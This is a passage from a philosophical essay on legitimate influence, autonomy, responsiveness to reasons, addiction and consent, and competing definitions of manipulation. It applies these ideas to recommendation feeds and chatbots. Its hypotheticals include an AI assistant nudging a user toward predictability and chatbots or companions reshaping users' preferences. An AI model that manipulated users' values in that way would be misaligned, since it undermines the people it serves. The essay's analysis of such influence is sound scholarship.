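Derk Pereboom devised a series of cases that make it hard to say which histories are bad. In each, Professor Plum kills someone named White for selfish reasons, after reasoning that meets the usual requirements for responsibility.

In the first of Pereboom's four cases, neuroscientists press a button just before Plum deliberates, which makes his reasoning strongly egoistic. In the second, they programmed him long ago, and he has since lived what looks like a normal life. In the third, his community trained him to be egoistic throughout his childhood. In the fourth, nobody has interfered with him, but the past and the laws of nature determine everything he does. Pereboom finds no relevant difference between any case and the next. He concludes that if Plum is not responsible in the first case, then neither Plum nor anyone else is responsible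 in a world like the fourth.

Anyone who wants to resist Pereboom's argument has to find where the cases begin to differ. Bypassing explains the first case well, since the neuroscientists interfere with a mind that is already working. It explains the second badly if they programmed Plum at the very start, when he had no capacities to bypass. De Marco and Cyr make this point about another of Mele's examples, in which a goddess designs an embryo so that the man it becomes will do what she wants thirty years later. McKenna starts from Pereboom's fourth case and works back to the first. He argues that an open-minded person should not be sure that Plum lacks responsibility in the fourth case and, if the cases really are alike, should not be sure of it in the first either.

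A criterion of legitimate influence can avoid part of this dispute, because the neuroscientists wrong Plum whether or not he is responsible for the killing, and the community probably does too. In the fourth case there is no influencer to accuse. De Marco and Cyr also describe Natalie, a gentle woman who goes to sleep one night. An electromagnetic storm reverses her values as she sleeps, and she wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour and does so. If Natalie is not responsible, then a person can lose their self-government through a bad history even where no influencer did anything wrong.

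### Does history matter at all?

Frankfurt replies that circumstances beyond our control make all of us what we are. He sees no difference in responsibility between a character that natural forces produced and one that a manipulator designed. He would accept that the new Beth is responsible for what she does. There is some sense in this, because somebody has to answer for her work and her promises after that night, and the dean could not plausibly do so.

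But a person may be responsible without being autonomous. De Marco and Cyr cite John Fischer's suggestion that when people hesitate over manipulated characters, they are noticing a loss of autonomy, which in his view responsibility does not require. McKenna once held that manipulated people are responsible for their actions but not for the characters they act from. Both proposals allow that the dean took something from Beth, which is all a historicist about influence needs to claim.

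The charge of circularity is more serious. Christman's conditions exclude "factors that inhibit self-reflection", and Mele relies on a distinction between bypassing a person's capacities and engaging them. Hypnosis is clearly an illegitimate influence. Grief, infatuation and fear of hell also stop people thinking clearly, but it is not obvious whether they are illegitimate. Defining illegitimate influences as those that undermine autonomy would be circular, because autonomy is what the theory is meant to explain. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on personal autonomy calls accounts incomplete if they merely stipulate which influences interfere with a person's thinking.

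One way to break the circle is to define bad influences by a further effect that can be checked, such as making a person less able to recognise reasons against what they are doing. Another is to count as bad any influence that destroys the self-respect or self-trust a person needs to form their own views. On either definition, the history of a desire would no longer be enough to decide whether an influence on it was legitimate, since a drug and a sermon would be equally suspect if they had the same effect on someone's thinking.

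### Changes people choose in advance

In the simplest good history, the person asked for the change. Mele tests this with Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful thought to make herself a heroin addict so that she can study the experience directly. She later realises that the experiment is more dangerous than she had thought and judges it best to get rid of her desire for heroin, but finds that she cannot. Although she developed the desire autonomously, she no longer possesses it autonomously.

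Weimer argues that Mele's later bypassing condition fails to capture this, because Alice bypassed nothing. He also thinks it would be a mistake to require people to be able to shed all their values. Martin Luther reportedly declared that he could "do no other", yet his convictions seem no less his own. But suppose someone had shown Luther, the evening before, reliable evidence that a rebellious translator had forged the biblical passages he relied on. If he could not take the evidence in, his convictions would begin to look like something that controlled him. Weimer concludes that people must be able to notice when new information gives them reason to reconsider a value, and then to act on what they decide.

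L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a different doubt about choosing in advance. Some experiences teach people what they could not have learned in any other way and change what they care about. Her examples include having a first child and becoming a vampire. People can't properly weigh such a change beforehand, because they don't know what it will be like or which preferences they will have afterwards. If they agree in advance, they do consent to the step, but they are poorly informed about the part that matters most. Paul suggests that people can still choose such a step rationally if they choose it to discover how their lives and preferences will turn out.

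Aspiration in Callard's sense, the kind of effort Daniel made with jazz, is gradual, unlike this leap. She calls Daniel's reasons for listening proleptic because they anticipate a value he hopes to grasp fully later. Unlike someone who becomes a vampire, he can change his mind along the way. Each concert gives him a slightly better idea of what he is after and a chance to give up if it begins to seem empty.

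### Keeping the power to change course

Ammann builds on Callard and judges the three jazz lovers by how far each person determines the change and whether they can still slow, halt or redirect it. The second part of this criterion is the exit test. Unlike Christman's conditions, it can be applied while the change is still going on, without working out what a past self would have said.

Ammann presents the criterion as a starting point and plans to test it on parenting and education, where it looks weakest. A seven-year-old cannot redirect her schooling, but learning to read hardly violates her autonomy. Adults, too, sometimes have good reason to give up the power to stop. A woman might hand over her phone and car keys for a thirty-day silent retreat because she knows she will want to leave on the fourth day. Ammann sees the appeal of such commitments, and also accepts that the criterion would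 forbid pressing a button that instantly made everyone peaceful, but thinks this is better than facing the dangers of dropping legitimacy as a standard.

Another of Weimer's cases raises a more practical difficulty. He imagines an addict with exceptional willpower and access to good treatment, who could stop if she decided to. But the drug keeps her from thinking about stopping, because she is always either enjoying the last dose or planning the next. An unlocked door, or a visible button for cancelling a subscription, is therefore weak evidence that people are free to leave. They also need occasions when leaving comes to mind, and enough clarity to consider it.

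*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause value change illegitimately nor prevent legitimate change. Ammann illustrates the second danger with George, who asks an AI assistant to suggest a hobby. If the assistant works only from the values George already has, or tries to make him more predictable, he is less likely to come across anything that would change those values. Ammann also draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's observation that explicit measures narrow attention. Students who aim at grades may stop noticing their own curiosity, and then they have little left to help them correct that aim.

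### What Finley's history would have to contain

As far as we know from the story, Finley's love of jazz passes the history test. The videos gave Finley music to hear and people explaining why they loved it, and Finley could presumably lose interest again, so Mele's condition doesn't apply. Finley had no earlier view of jazz to defend and probably wouldn't have resisted acquiring a taste for it. The habit of watching the videos may not pass, because someone who had foreseen the nights of compulsive viewing might well have resisted them, and we don't know whether Finley could have cut back.

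To settle that, an investigator would need to know which videos Finley searched for, which the feed supplied, and what the company had set the system to maximise. They would also want to know what happened when Finley tried to watch something else or stop watching. If the feed kept showing jazz videos after Finley marked them as unwanted, or the app sent a notification ten minutes after Finley closed it, stopping was harder than it looked. The company probably has records of most of this.

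It is less likely to show what Finley wanted beforehand. An old playlist or a message to a friend might help, but few people write down their attitude to something they have never thought about. An investigator could show Finley the log of recommendations and ask for a reaction. It would be much better to do this in the second week than in the second year, because by then Finley would be reading the log as a jazz lover.

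## Responsiveness to reasons

The reasons test examines whether a person can see reasons against what they are doing and whether they can act on those reasons. It makes sense to examine the first ability directly if a drug and a sermon are equally suspect when they leave a person without it.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the best-known account of responsiveness to reasons in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Their subject was moral responsibility, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on personal autonomy counts their view among the accounts of self-government. The entry suggests that reasons might matter to self-government because most people want to do what they have good reason to do. If something prevents them from seeing that an act is unreasonable, there is a sense in which they never authorised it.

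### The mechanism behind an action

Fischer and Ravizza apply the test to the "mechanism", their word for whatever in the person's thinking actually produced the action, rather than asking whether the person would have acted differently if given a good reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why with an example. Frank Zappa is playing the banjo because he feels like it. Unknown to him, a demon called Jerry Garcia will take over his mind if he shows any sign of stopping. If Jimi Hendrix asked him to play the guitar, Zappa would normally be glad to, but the demon would keep him at the banjo. Zappa therefore cannot do otherwise. Yet on Fischer and Ravizza's view he plays freely, because the demon never has to act and Zappa's own thinking, left alone, would have responded to Hendrix.

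A subscription service can resemble the demon when it makes cancelling almost impossible for a customer who has never wanted to cancel. Her reasons for staying are her own, so she passes the reasons test, even though the arrangement would fail the exit test.

Responding to reasons takes both receptivity, the ability to recognise them, and reactivity, the ability to act on them. Burdman (2021), in *A Pluralistic Account of Degrees of Control in Addiction*, describes how each can fail. Many smokers accept that they should quit, given how much they want a long and healthy life, but their reactivity fails and they keep smoking. Other addicted people deny that the drug is harming them, which is a failure of receptivity.

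### How responsive a person has to be

Fischer and Ravizza distinguish three grades of responsiveness to reasons. All three concern what would happen in imagined situations where the person has a sufficient reason (one good enough to settle the matter) to do something else.

A mechanism is strongly responsive to reasons if it would produce a different action in the most similar situation where the person has sufficient reason to act differently. This is too much to require for free action, because nobody who knowingly did wrong would count as acting freely. A thief who knows that stealing is wrong, for example, already has sufficient reason to stop and ignores it.

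A mechanism is weakly responsive to reasons if there is at least one possible situation, however remote, in which there is sufficient reason to act differently and the mechanism would produce a different action. This condition is too weak, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Matilda is having a wonderful time waltzing and would stop for exactly $1,000, but not for $1,001 or any other sum. She counts as weakly responsive, even though nobody could understand why she would stop only for that sum.

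The moderate grade, which Fischer and Ravizza settle on, requires a person to recognise a range of reasons, including some moral ones, that fit together in a way an outsider could understand. But the person needs to act on only one of these reasons in some possible situation. Matilda passes if she would stop dancing for $1,000 or more, and for other inducements of similar weight. She would pass even if she heard that her mother was badly hurt, admitted that she ought to go, and carried on dancing. Fischer and Ravizza require so little reactivity because they think it is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any reason it recognises.

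They add that the mechanism must be the person's own. People make it their own, usually as they grow up, by coming to see that their choices affect the world and that others can fairly hold them to account. People must reach these beliefs in an appropriate way, which excludes brainwashing. Andrew Eshleman objects that someone could then escape responsibility by refusing to think of himself as responsible, even though that refusal is often part of what we blame him for.

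### A drinker who would stop for a large enough reason

Burdman describes two men who get drunk on beer on the same night. Mark drinks occasionally and John has severe alcoholism. An onlooker would see no difference between them, and either would stop drinking if he believed that one more bottle would kill him immediately. To apply the three grades, suppose also that John has an early shift the next morning, that Mark has the day off, and that they would respond to various reasons as follows.

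| Reason to stop drinking tonight | Would John see its force? | Would John stop? | Would Mark stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early shift tomorrow | Yes | No | Yes |
| A promise to his daughter | Yes | No | Yes |
| £100 to leave the bar now | Yes | No | Yes |
| £5,000 to leave the bar now | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The next bottle would kill him at once | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Mark meets all three grades of responsiveness. John isn't strongly responsive, because he has a sufficient reason to stop drinking and is ignoring it. He is weakly responsive, since he would stop for £5,000. He also seems to be moderately responsive, because he understands every reason on the list and would act on at least one. If he accepts that other people may fairly blame him for his drinking, the mechanism is also his own. So John apparently has all the control that Fischer and Ravizza require, which is counterintuitive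 given that his alcoholism is severe.

They anticipated the difficulty with a character called Brown, who is addicted to an intensely pleasurable drug, Plezu, and would refuse it only when a very strong reason gave him "considerably more energy or focus". They think a different mechanism would then be at work, so Brown's refusal would not be evidence about the mechanism he normally acts on. By the same reasoning, John's response to £5,000 would not count, and he would fail the moderate grade. Michael McKenna replies that nothing supports this reading. It is simpler to say that one mechanism reacts only to strong reasons, but then the fact that a mechanism reacts to one reason does not show that it can react to others. Ishtiyaque Haji tries to repair the account by defining the mechanism as the desire that moves the person, everything that gives the desire its strength, and the person's values.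 Defined this way, a severe addict's mechanism reacts to too few reasons for the addict to count as acting freely.

Burdman avoids the problem by treating control as a matter of degree. Control increases with the number of sufficient reasons a person would respond to, so John has some control but much less than Mark. This view is more convincing than either verdict about John on its own. It is consistent with the evidence that addicted people respond to incentives, which Perring (2011) reviews in *Bridging the Gap between Philosophers of Mind and Brain Researchers*. It also separates addiction from habit. A woman who eats the same breakfast every day may be annoyed when she can't have it, but she would skip it for hundreds of reasons.

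On Burdman's account, control also varies with the setting. John might drink less in front of people whose opinion he fears, and more among friends who make refusing unpleasant. A single interview in a quiet office could therefore be a poor guide to how he behaves in a bar.

### Desires that reasons do not weaken

People can respond to a reason by not acting on a desire, but a reason can also weaken the desire itself. In February 2022, nearly a hundred people in Buenos Aires took cocaine from a contaminated batch, and twenty-four of them died. Three survivors were back in hospital the day after their discharge because they had used what was left of the same cocaine. Burdman, in *Recalcitrant Desires in Addiction*, assumes that the three were addicted, since details about them are not public. He is most puzzled that they still wanted that cocaine.

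Most desires fade when a person comes to think badly of them. Burdman's example is Emilio, who loved hunting with his father as a boy. At college he gradually came to object to hunting, and in time he lost any urge to hunt. Burdman argues that addictive desires persist despite bad experiences and the person's own disapproval, and that they return very often. A person can therefore eventually give in even if no single craving is especially strong.

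Emilio's case may be more useful than John's for judging influence on preferences. When someone has given a person a new desire, we can ask whether it would fade if the person came to see less value in its object. If it would not, the desire has become partly independent of the person's judgement, even if the person can usually resist acting on it.

### Wolf and the ability to see what is good

Fischer and Ravizza require a sane and coherent pattern of reasons, but not a correct one. Susan Wolf requires more, arguing in *Freedom within Reason* (1990) that free and responsible people must be able to act in accordance with "the True and the Good". It follows, in her view, that people who cannot help doing the right thing for the right reasons lose no freedom worth having, because being able to act irrationally would not make them any freer. But people who do wrong deserve blame only if they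 could have done what reason required.

Tom Hill's example of a deferential wife, discussed in *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy* (Knutzen 2020), helps to show what Wolf's requirement adds. The wife buys the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he wants, and tends not to form interests of her own. She is proud to serve him. She may respond sensibly to a wide range of reasons, nearly all of them about his wishes, and she may well be moved by moral reasons too. That could be enough for Fischer and Ravizza. On a view like Wolf's, we would also have to ask whether she can see that her own interests matter.

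Knutzen applies this kind of view to autonomy, and treats the capacity to track what genuinely matters as more basic than whether a desire is authentically one's own. This could seem illiberal, since a government that thought it knew what mattered could declare anyone who disagreed incompetent. Knutzen argues that such views, properly understood, need not conflict with liberal commitments. It helps that they require only the capacity to track what matters, so someone who sees the value of a quiet evening but goes out anyway can still meet the requirement.

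Wolf's requirement is still hard to use as a criterion of legitimate influence. An official applying it would need a view about what is good, but legitimacy was supposed to be separate from whether the new preference is good. Her asymmetry is also a problem because it implies that if the drug in the violent man's coffee made him gentle for the right reasons and unable to be anything else, he would be no less free afterwards, even though somebody had drugged him without asking.

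### Othello

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on autonomy objects that people can govern themselves without understanding what they are doing. Othello kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes that she has been unfaithful. He fails to do what he has good reason to do, but he is still the author of the killing. The entry argues that he would have been accountable even if he had been too jealous or stubborn to respond to any evidence of her innocence, unless we also say that nobody is accountable for acts that result from a character they did not choose.

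Shakespeare's Othello is a weak counterexample because he does respond to evidence. A handkerchief helps to convince him of the affair, and he sees his mistake when Emilia explains how her husband, Iago, came to have it. The altered Othello, whom no evidence could persuade, is a harder case. Fischer and Ravizza could say that he was responsible earlier, when he let his jealousy grow. Another reply is that he may be responsible without being autonomous, as Beth may be. Neither reply is wholly satisfying, because plenty of stubborn people ignore good evidence all their lives, and nobody doubts that they run their own lives.

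The objection is weaker if the test is whether a person's responsiveness to reasons has changed. A man's stubbornness gives us no reason to suspect the influencer if he was already stubborn before they met. But if he used to weigh evidence about his wife like anyone else and could no longer do so after a month in someone's company, that change needs explaining.

Iago also shows that testing whether someone responds to reasons reveals little about the person influencing them. He succeeds because Othello responds to what looks like evidence. Othello was fairly responsive to reasons when the lies began, and the problem was that Iago was lying. Whether manipulation always bypasses reason is therefore a separate question.

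### A manipulator who improves someone's reasoning

The same entry points out that someone could manipulate a person's brain so that each of their endorsements was highly responsive to reasons. We can imagine a similar case in which a woman drinks too much and her husband secretly adds a medicine to her tea that removes the craving. A month later she thinks more clearly, notices things she used to avoid, and acts on them. She is more responsive to reasons than she has been for years, but her husband should still have asked her before giving her the medicine.

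Fischer and Ravizza can answer that Beth's new mechanism is not yet her own. This works for sudden changes like hers, but McKenna, Mele and Eleonore Stump have argued that a manipulator could also produce the beliefs through which a person takes responsibility. In reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fischer granted in 2006 that Professor Plum is responsible, though not blameworthy, in all three of Pereboom's manipulation cases. In another reply, which Pereboom discusses in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer holds that Plum is not responsible when the neuroscientists intervene directly, because the mechanism is not his own, but can be responsible if they acted only at the start of his life.

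Haji's tidier approach treats responsiveness to reasons as sufficient for control and adds a separate condition that the person's values be authentic. A child who is sweet only because someone beat sweetness into him may control what he does, but his values are not authentic. Separating the two conditions seems right for judging influence, since the woman with the medicated tea controls her life better than before even though her husband wronged her.

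### Where to draw the line

Burdman treats control as a matter of degree, so we can describe John's control without deciding whether he has enough of it, although a court or a hospital still has to decide. There is also no settled way to measure control. Burdman cites one proposal that measures the proportion of relevant situations in which the person would respond, and another that measures how different the nearest such situation is from the actual one. The two can give different results. For example, John might leave the bar if his mother appeared at the door, which could easily happen, but for almost nothing else. He would then do well on the second measure and badly on the first.

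A comparison can partly replace an absolute threshold. An investigator could ask whether a person is less responsive to reasons about one matter than they used to be, or than they are about other matters of similar importance. Someone must still decide how large a difference is worrying. Doctors have long faced the same difficulty, and they manage it by choosing a cut-off and allowing clinical judgement to override it.

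### How doctors assess the capacity to decide

Researchers may need to check that a patient can decide whether to join a clinical trial before the patient enrolls. *Decision-making capacity for research participation among addicted people* (Morán-Sánchez, Luna and colleagues, 2016) used the most common instrument for this, a structured interview called the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research. The interviewer describes a study, asks questions that test four abilities, and scores each answer from 0 to 2.

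| Ability | What the interviewer checks | Questions | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Whether the person grasps the relevant information | 13 | 26 |
| Appreciation | Whether they see how taking part would affect their own situation | 3 | 6 |
| Reasoning | Whether they can use the information to reach a decision | 4 | 8 |
| Expressing a choice | Whether they can say what they have decided | 1 | 2 |

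The instrument has no official pass mark. The researchers required at least 20 points for understanding, which they had judged beforehand to be minimally adequate for this study, and left the final decision to clinicians. They interviewed outpatients in Spain with substance use disorders and a comparison group with conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. Nobody in the substance use group was intoxicated or in acute withdrawal when they consented.

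The researchers judged 67.3% of the 52 people with substance use disorders capable of consenting, against 84.0% of the 50 people in the comparison group. They report that the difference was not statistically significant, but the groups were small and the p-value was 0.05, so the study is weak evidence that the two groups are equally capable. The people with substance use disorders scored lower on average for understanding (20.1 against 23.0) and lower for appreciation, but about the same for reasoning. They had also spent fewer years in education, and all five of them with a university degree were judged capable, so schooling may explain part of the gap. The result still counts against presuming that a person with such a diagnosis cannot consent.

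Nearly all of this interview measures what Fischer and Ravizza call receptivity. It comes closest to measuring reactivity when it asks people to state a choice, which John could do at six in the evening. A person could get full marks and still be unable to refuse what they were offered. The study did not test for this, because it offered people an imaginary headache pill that nobody craved.

### Consenting to a trial of prescribed heroin

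The issue is much more acute when researchers offer people the drug they are addicted to, as in some trials that tested whether prescribing heroin helps people who are dependent on it. Participants in these trials have to give informed consent.

Louis Charland argued in 2002 that researchers running trials that offer free heroin should presume that people addicted to it are incompetent to consent unless someone proves otherwise. He relied on neuroscientific research suggesting that regular heroin use changes the brain systems behind motivation, and concluded that an addicted person cannot refuse free heroin. Burdman quotes his claim that compulsions "usually nullify any semblance of voluntary choice" in decisions about the drug. Charland did not want to ban the trials. He suggested that someone else might consent on the person's behalf, or that researchers might lower the standard of competence.

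Foddy and Savulescu (2006), in *Addiction and autonomy*, reject the presumption that heroin addicts are incompetent. They argue that addicts who approach researchers are likely to be sober and able to think rationally. They regard the desire for heroin as a strong appetite of an ordinary kind, and hold that only an irresistible force would make a choice non-autonomous. They also argue that wanting something harmful does not show that a person's thinking is irrational. They conclude that a sober heroin addict must count as competent.

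Much of this dispute is about what degree of responsiveness to require. Charland denies that addicted people can react to reasons against taking heroin. Foddy and Savulescu reply that addicted people can, and treat any force that can be resisted as harmless. Their view is close to requiring only weak responsiveness, and John shows how little that guarantees.

Henden, in *Heroin Addiction and Voluntary Choice*, thinks both sides focus on the wrong question. On Henden's account, a choice is involuntary when the person makes it because they believe they have no acceptable alternative, even if the belief is false. Someone who hands over money at gunpoint acts involuntarily even if the robbery turns out to be a prank. A person invited to join a heroin trial can join and get free heroin, decline and buy heroin on the street, or stop using it. Even an irresistible desire for heroin would rule out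 only the last option. If the person finds buying on the street acceptable but prefers the trial, their consent is voluntary.

Henden still agrees with Charland that researchers should not presume competence. People with long-standing heroin addictions often feel powerless and hopeless, which may distort their beliefs about their options. His argument about the three options is persuasive, but hopelessness varies from person to person, which is a reason to assess people individually, as Henden and Bærøe recommend in *Providing free heroin to addicts participating in research*. They expect to find that some people can consent voluntarily and others can't. Neil Levy's *Addiction, Autonomy, and Informed Consent* (2015) reaches a similar position through a different argument. Levy accepts that addiction impairs autonomy, but only in certain circumstances, and defends addicted people's capacity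 to take part in research.

A person's options also depend on other people. Steel, Marchand and Oviedo-Joekes, in *Our Life Depends on This Drug*, object to treating the issue purely as one of competence when people have unequal access to injectable treatment outside trials. If the trial is the only clinic that will help, a participant may be right to think there is no acceptable alternative. An interview could then find no flaw in her reasoning, because the problem would lie in what the health service offers.

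The Spanish figures cannot decide the matter. The study had no group defined by heroin use.

### What a reasons test of a chatbot user might look like

Suppose Nadia, a nurse, has talked to a chatbot about her future most nights for three months. She now wants to give up nursing and make pottery for a living, which she had never considered before. She is happy about the plan. Somebody wants to know whether the conversations have left her able to consider reasons against it.

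An interviewer could begin by asking Nadia for the best case for staying in nursing. If she can only produce a caricature, that suggests poor receptivity. The interviewer could then show her new evidence, such as the financial accounts of a local potter who earns a third of what Nadia expects to, and see whether her confidence changes. The interviewer should also try a bad argument, perhaps a horoscope warning against clay. If every argument shakes her confidence, she is no more responsive to the quality of reasons than if none did.

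If Nadia stood firm, she would not necessarily be unresponsive to reasons. She may have already seen such figures and decided that she could live on the money. The interviewer would need to ask what would change her mind, and whether she is equally hard to persuade about something she has never discussed with the chatbot, such as where to live. If she weighs evidence about flats normally but dismisses all evidence about pottery, the difference is worth investigating.

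Who delivers the evidence may also matter. The interviewer could have an accountant present some of the figures and the chatbot present others of equal weight. If Nadia accepts only what the chatbot confirms, her receptivity to reasons depends partly on the chatbot. People defer to doctors in much the same way, often sensibly, so the interviewer would also need to find out whether she would trust the chatbot less after seeing it make serious mistakes.

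None of this shows what she would do. A follow-up a month later could check whether she had acted on any reason she accepted, for example by keeping one shift a week until the pottery sold. Ruth's case, with her AI companion, shows why this is necessary. News of the choir makes her waver, so she is receptive to reasons, but she still spends her Thursdays at home. She would presumably leave the conversation at once if her daughter were ill. She therefore has some control over her evenings, but finding out how much would mean watching several Thursdays.

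### Finley's reasons

Finley's love of jazz very probably passes the test. Nothing in the story suggests that Finley couldn't take in a bad review, or would choose a concert over a friend's wedding. The word "obsessed" is a reason to check, including whether Finley's enthusiasm would cool if Finley came to find the music shallow, as Emilio's enthusiasm for hunting did. The feed presumably offered few arguments for spending the time and money on something else, but Finley could still respond to such arguments if a friend raised them. Elsa might hear the same friend's doubts only as proof that outsiders do not understand. If so, she fails the test, even though she may well endorse her love of jazz.

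Finley's late-night watching is closer to John's drinking. At one in the morning Finley may know about the early start and keep scrolling, which is receptivity without much reactivity. A phone call would probably stop the scrolling, so Finley has much more control than John. The company could measure how much more by interrupting the feed at midnight to show when Finley's alarm is set and recording how often Finley stops.

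## What makes influence manipulative

To explain what Iago did wrong, we need a criterion for the influencer's act, because no test of Othello's mind can show the fault. This fault is usually called manipulation.

Philosophers contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers honest reasons and evidence, and with coercion, which uses force or threats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) warns against applying the word to everything in between. If all such influence were manipulation, and manipulation were always wrong, only rational persuasion would be legitimate. In the entry's running example, Irving has run out of arguments for getting Tonya to do what he wants. He could charm her, make her feel guilty, nag her, or undermine her confidence until she relies on his judgement. The nagging would be obvious to Tonya, but undermining her confidence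 works best if she doesn't notice. A definition of manipulation has to explain what such open and hidden tactics have in common.

### Getting around someone's reason

Many philosophers have held that manipulators bypass the reasoning of the people they influence. Subliminal advertising would be a clear example if it worked as well as people imagine, and the dean's brainwashing of Beth is another. But Tonya thinks about most of what Irving does to her, so he would not count as a manipulator if manipulation strictly required bypassing her reasoning. Defenders of this view therefore add that manipulators may also subvert reasoning, by interfering with it or exploiting its flaws.

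In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) describes a doctor who exploits such a flaw. His ninety-year-old patient demands a scarce treatment that he has already decided not to give her. To avoid hurting her, he tells her, truthfully, that one in ten patients do not survive it, and she turns it down. She would have insisted on it if he had told her that nine in ten survive.

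Gorin's main claim is that people can manipulate others using only good reasons and sound arguments. Suppose a man plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months. To win your trust, he spends those months giving you sensible advice and making true claims that you can easily check. But he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. If you later read his diary, you could fairly conclude that he had been manipulating you, even though you followed his advice because it was good. Gorin argues that manipulators choose reasons for their effect, and that a good reason is sometimes the most effective.

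Massimo Renzo's 2025 account, as the encyclopedia entry describes it, still ties manipulation to reasoning. In his view, manipulators use people's own reasoning to get them to do the wrong thing, or the right thing for a wrong reason. This covers the doctor, because the wording of a statistic is no reason to refuse a treatment. The man with the diary is harder to explain. Renzo could say that you had a reason to distrust him and that he concealed it. Gorin answers that the reason never arose, since the man left before he could lie. That seems unconvincing, because nobody knew during those two months that he would leave.

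The idea is also too broad if it counts every non-rational influence as manipulative. Few people would call it manipulative to wear a smart suit to an interview or to show a smoker a photograph of diseased lungs, even though the employer learns very little about the candidate's usual behaviour from the suit and the smoker may learn nothing new from the photograph.

### Hidden influence

The doctor and the man with the diary both hide something. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they apply this definition to information technology that covertly exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. A shopping app that detects when a customer is tired and saves its offers for those evenings would be an example. Their view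 explains why manipulation threatens autonomy, since the customer cannot question or refuse an influence she doesn't know about.

But much manipulation is open. In one test case from Sunstein's *Manipulation*, a father who wants his adult child to visit points out that he spent years raising the child, that it wasn't always fun, and that he may not live much longer. The child may know exactly what the father is doing and book the flight anyway. In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk rejects the hidden-influence view because of such cases. Some defenders reply that the influencer's intention is hidden, but the father's intention is obvious too.

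In their 2023 analysis of AI systems, Carroll and colleagues treat secrecy as a likely requirement for manipulation. They call open influence persuasion if the person knowingly accepts it, and coercion if the person knows about it but does not accept it. Neither label suits the father, because his child may resent the guilt but could still stay at home and suffer only a bad conscience.

### Causing a mistake

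Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Iago gives Othello false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy. A guilt trip makes someone feel more guilt than they should. Noggle judged manipulation by the influencer's own standards, so a preacher who sincerely fears hell does not manipulate people by frightening them with it.

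Gorin objects to Noggle's account that some manipulators want people to behave reasonably. A doctor might word the odds so that a severely depressed patient chooses what the patient's own considered judgement favours. Noggle can reply that the doctor may still have to cause a misplaced fear to get the patient to make the sensible choice.

Pressure is a greater difficulty, because a parent who buys a phone to stop a teenager's nagging need not have any false belief or misplaced emotion. Noggle's *Manipulation* (2025) therefore widens the definition to any influence that works by introducing a mistake into a person's mental states or processes. Pressure, he argues, works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. This fits a parent who gives in while still thinking the purchase unwise. But another parent who was also nagged might calmly decide that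 a quiet week is worth the price of the phone, and so not act against their own judgement.

To cover changes in preference, the account also needs a standard for when a taste is mistaken. It is much less clear what would make a new love of jazz a mistake than what makes a belief about jazz false.

### Indifference to reasons

According to Klenk, people manipulate when they try to influence someone without caring whether their method reveals reasons for that person to think, feel or act as intended. He first called this carelessness, but changed the term to indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation* because "carelessness" suggested lazy people rather than clever schemers. His example is people who share fake news to show which group they belong to. They may not be trying to deceive anyone, but they did not choose the story to inform anyone either.

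This definition works well for the awkward cases. The teenager would nag just as hard if the phone were a bad idea. The man with the diary gave good advice to build trust, and would presumably have used flattery if that had worked better.

Klenk's account of manipulation covers too much. A job candidate who wears a smart suit wants to make an impression, whether or not the suit reveals a reason to hire her. A film composer who uses a few violins to make an audience cry may be just as indifferent to reasons. Klenk could call these cases harmless manipulation, and Cohen (2025) does argue that manipulation, though often morally bad, is not inherently so. But then calling an influence manipulative would not tell us whether it was legitimate. We would also need to know, for instance, that the audience had bought tickets to have their feelings stirred.

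### Doing without an exact definition

*Defining Manipulation*, the opening chapter of Sunstein's book (2025), describes manipulation as influence that does not respect a person's "capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". His earlier definition, in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, covered influence that did not sufficiently engage or appeal to this capacity. The new wording fits the violins better, because using them engages little deliberation but is not disrespectful. It is also vaguer, since people who disagree about whether the father's speech was manipulative will probably also disagree about whether it was disrespectful.

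Sunstein doubts that any single definition covers all manipulation, but thinks an approximate one is enough for a legal right against the worst forms. Cohen argues that no set of conditions could define manipulation. He thinks an influence is more or less manipulative depending on how many typical features it has, such as exploiting a weakness or departing from what people would expect in the situation. Anne Barnhill suggests asking which feature of an influence prompted the complaint and whether that feature is objectionable. This is the most useful advice for judging legitimacy, because different features need different remedies. For example, the patient needed both figures, and the father's child needs to be able to say no without a scene.

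### Nudges

Whether a nudge is manipulative depends on which account of manipulation one accepts. Suppose a cafeteria manager puts fruit at eye level so that people will eat more of it. This seems manipulative on Klenk's account, because the position of an apple reveals no reason to eat it, but it may not be on Noggle's, since choosing an apple is hardly a mistake. Customers can all see where the fruit is, though few know why it is there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative.

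Sunstein argues that general objections to nudging are pointless because nudges are inevitable. A pension form must have some default, and the manager has to put something at eye level. The encyclopedia entry answers with the example of Jones, who is taking a crowded underground train to a job interview. Passengers cannot avoid bumping into one another, but that does not entitle Jones to bump a rival candidate out of the door. The answer is persuasive, but it shows only that inevitability is no excuse. Jones's purpose is also much worse than the manager's.

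Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, doubts that nudges are inevitable, since an employer could require staff to choose whether to join the pension plan. He adds that many choices come out much the same however they are worded. He accepts that people lack the attention to make every choice actively, so some defaults have to stay. Sunstein wants officials to be transparent and to avoid manipulation, so the two views are closer than they first appear. Koralus worries more about scale, because while a cafeteria shapes one meal, an AI agent could frame most of the choices in a person's day.

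### Would the influence survive being found out?

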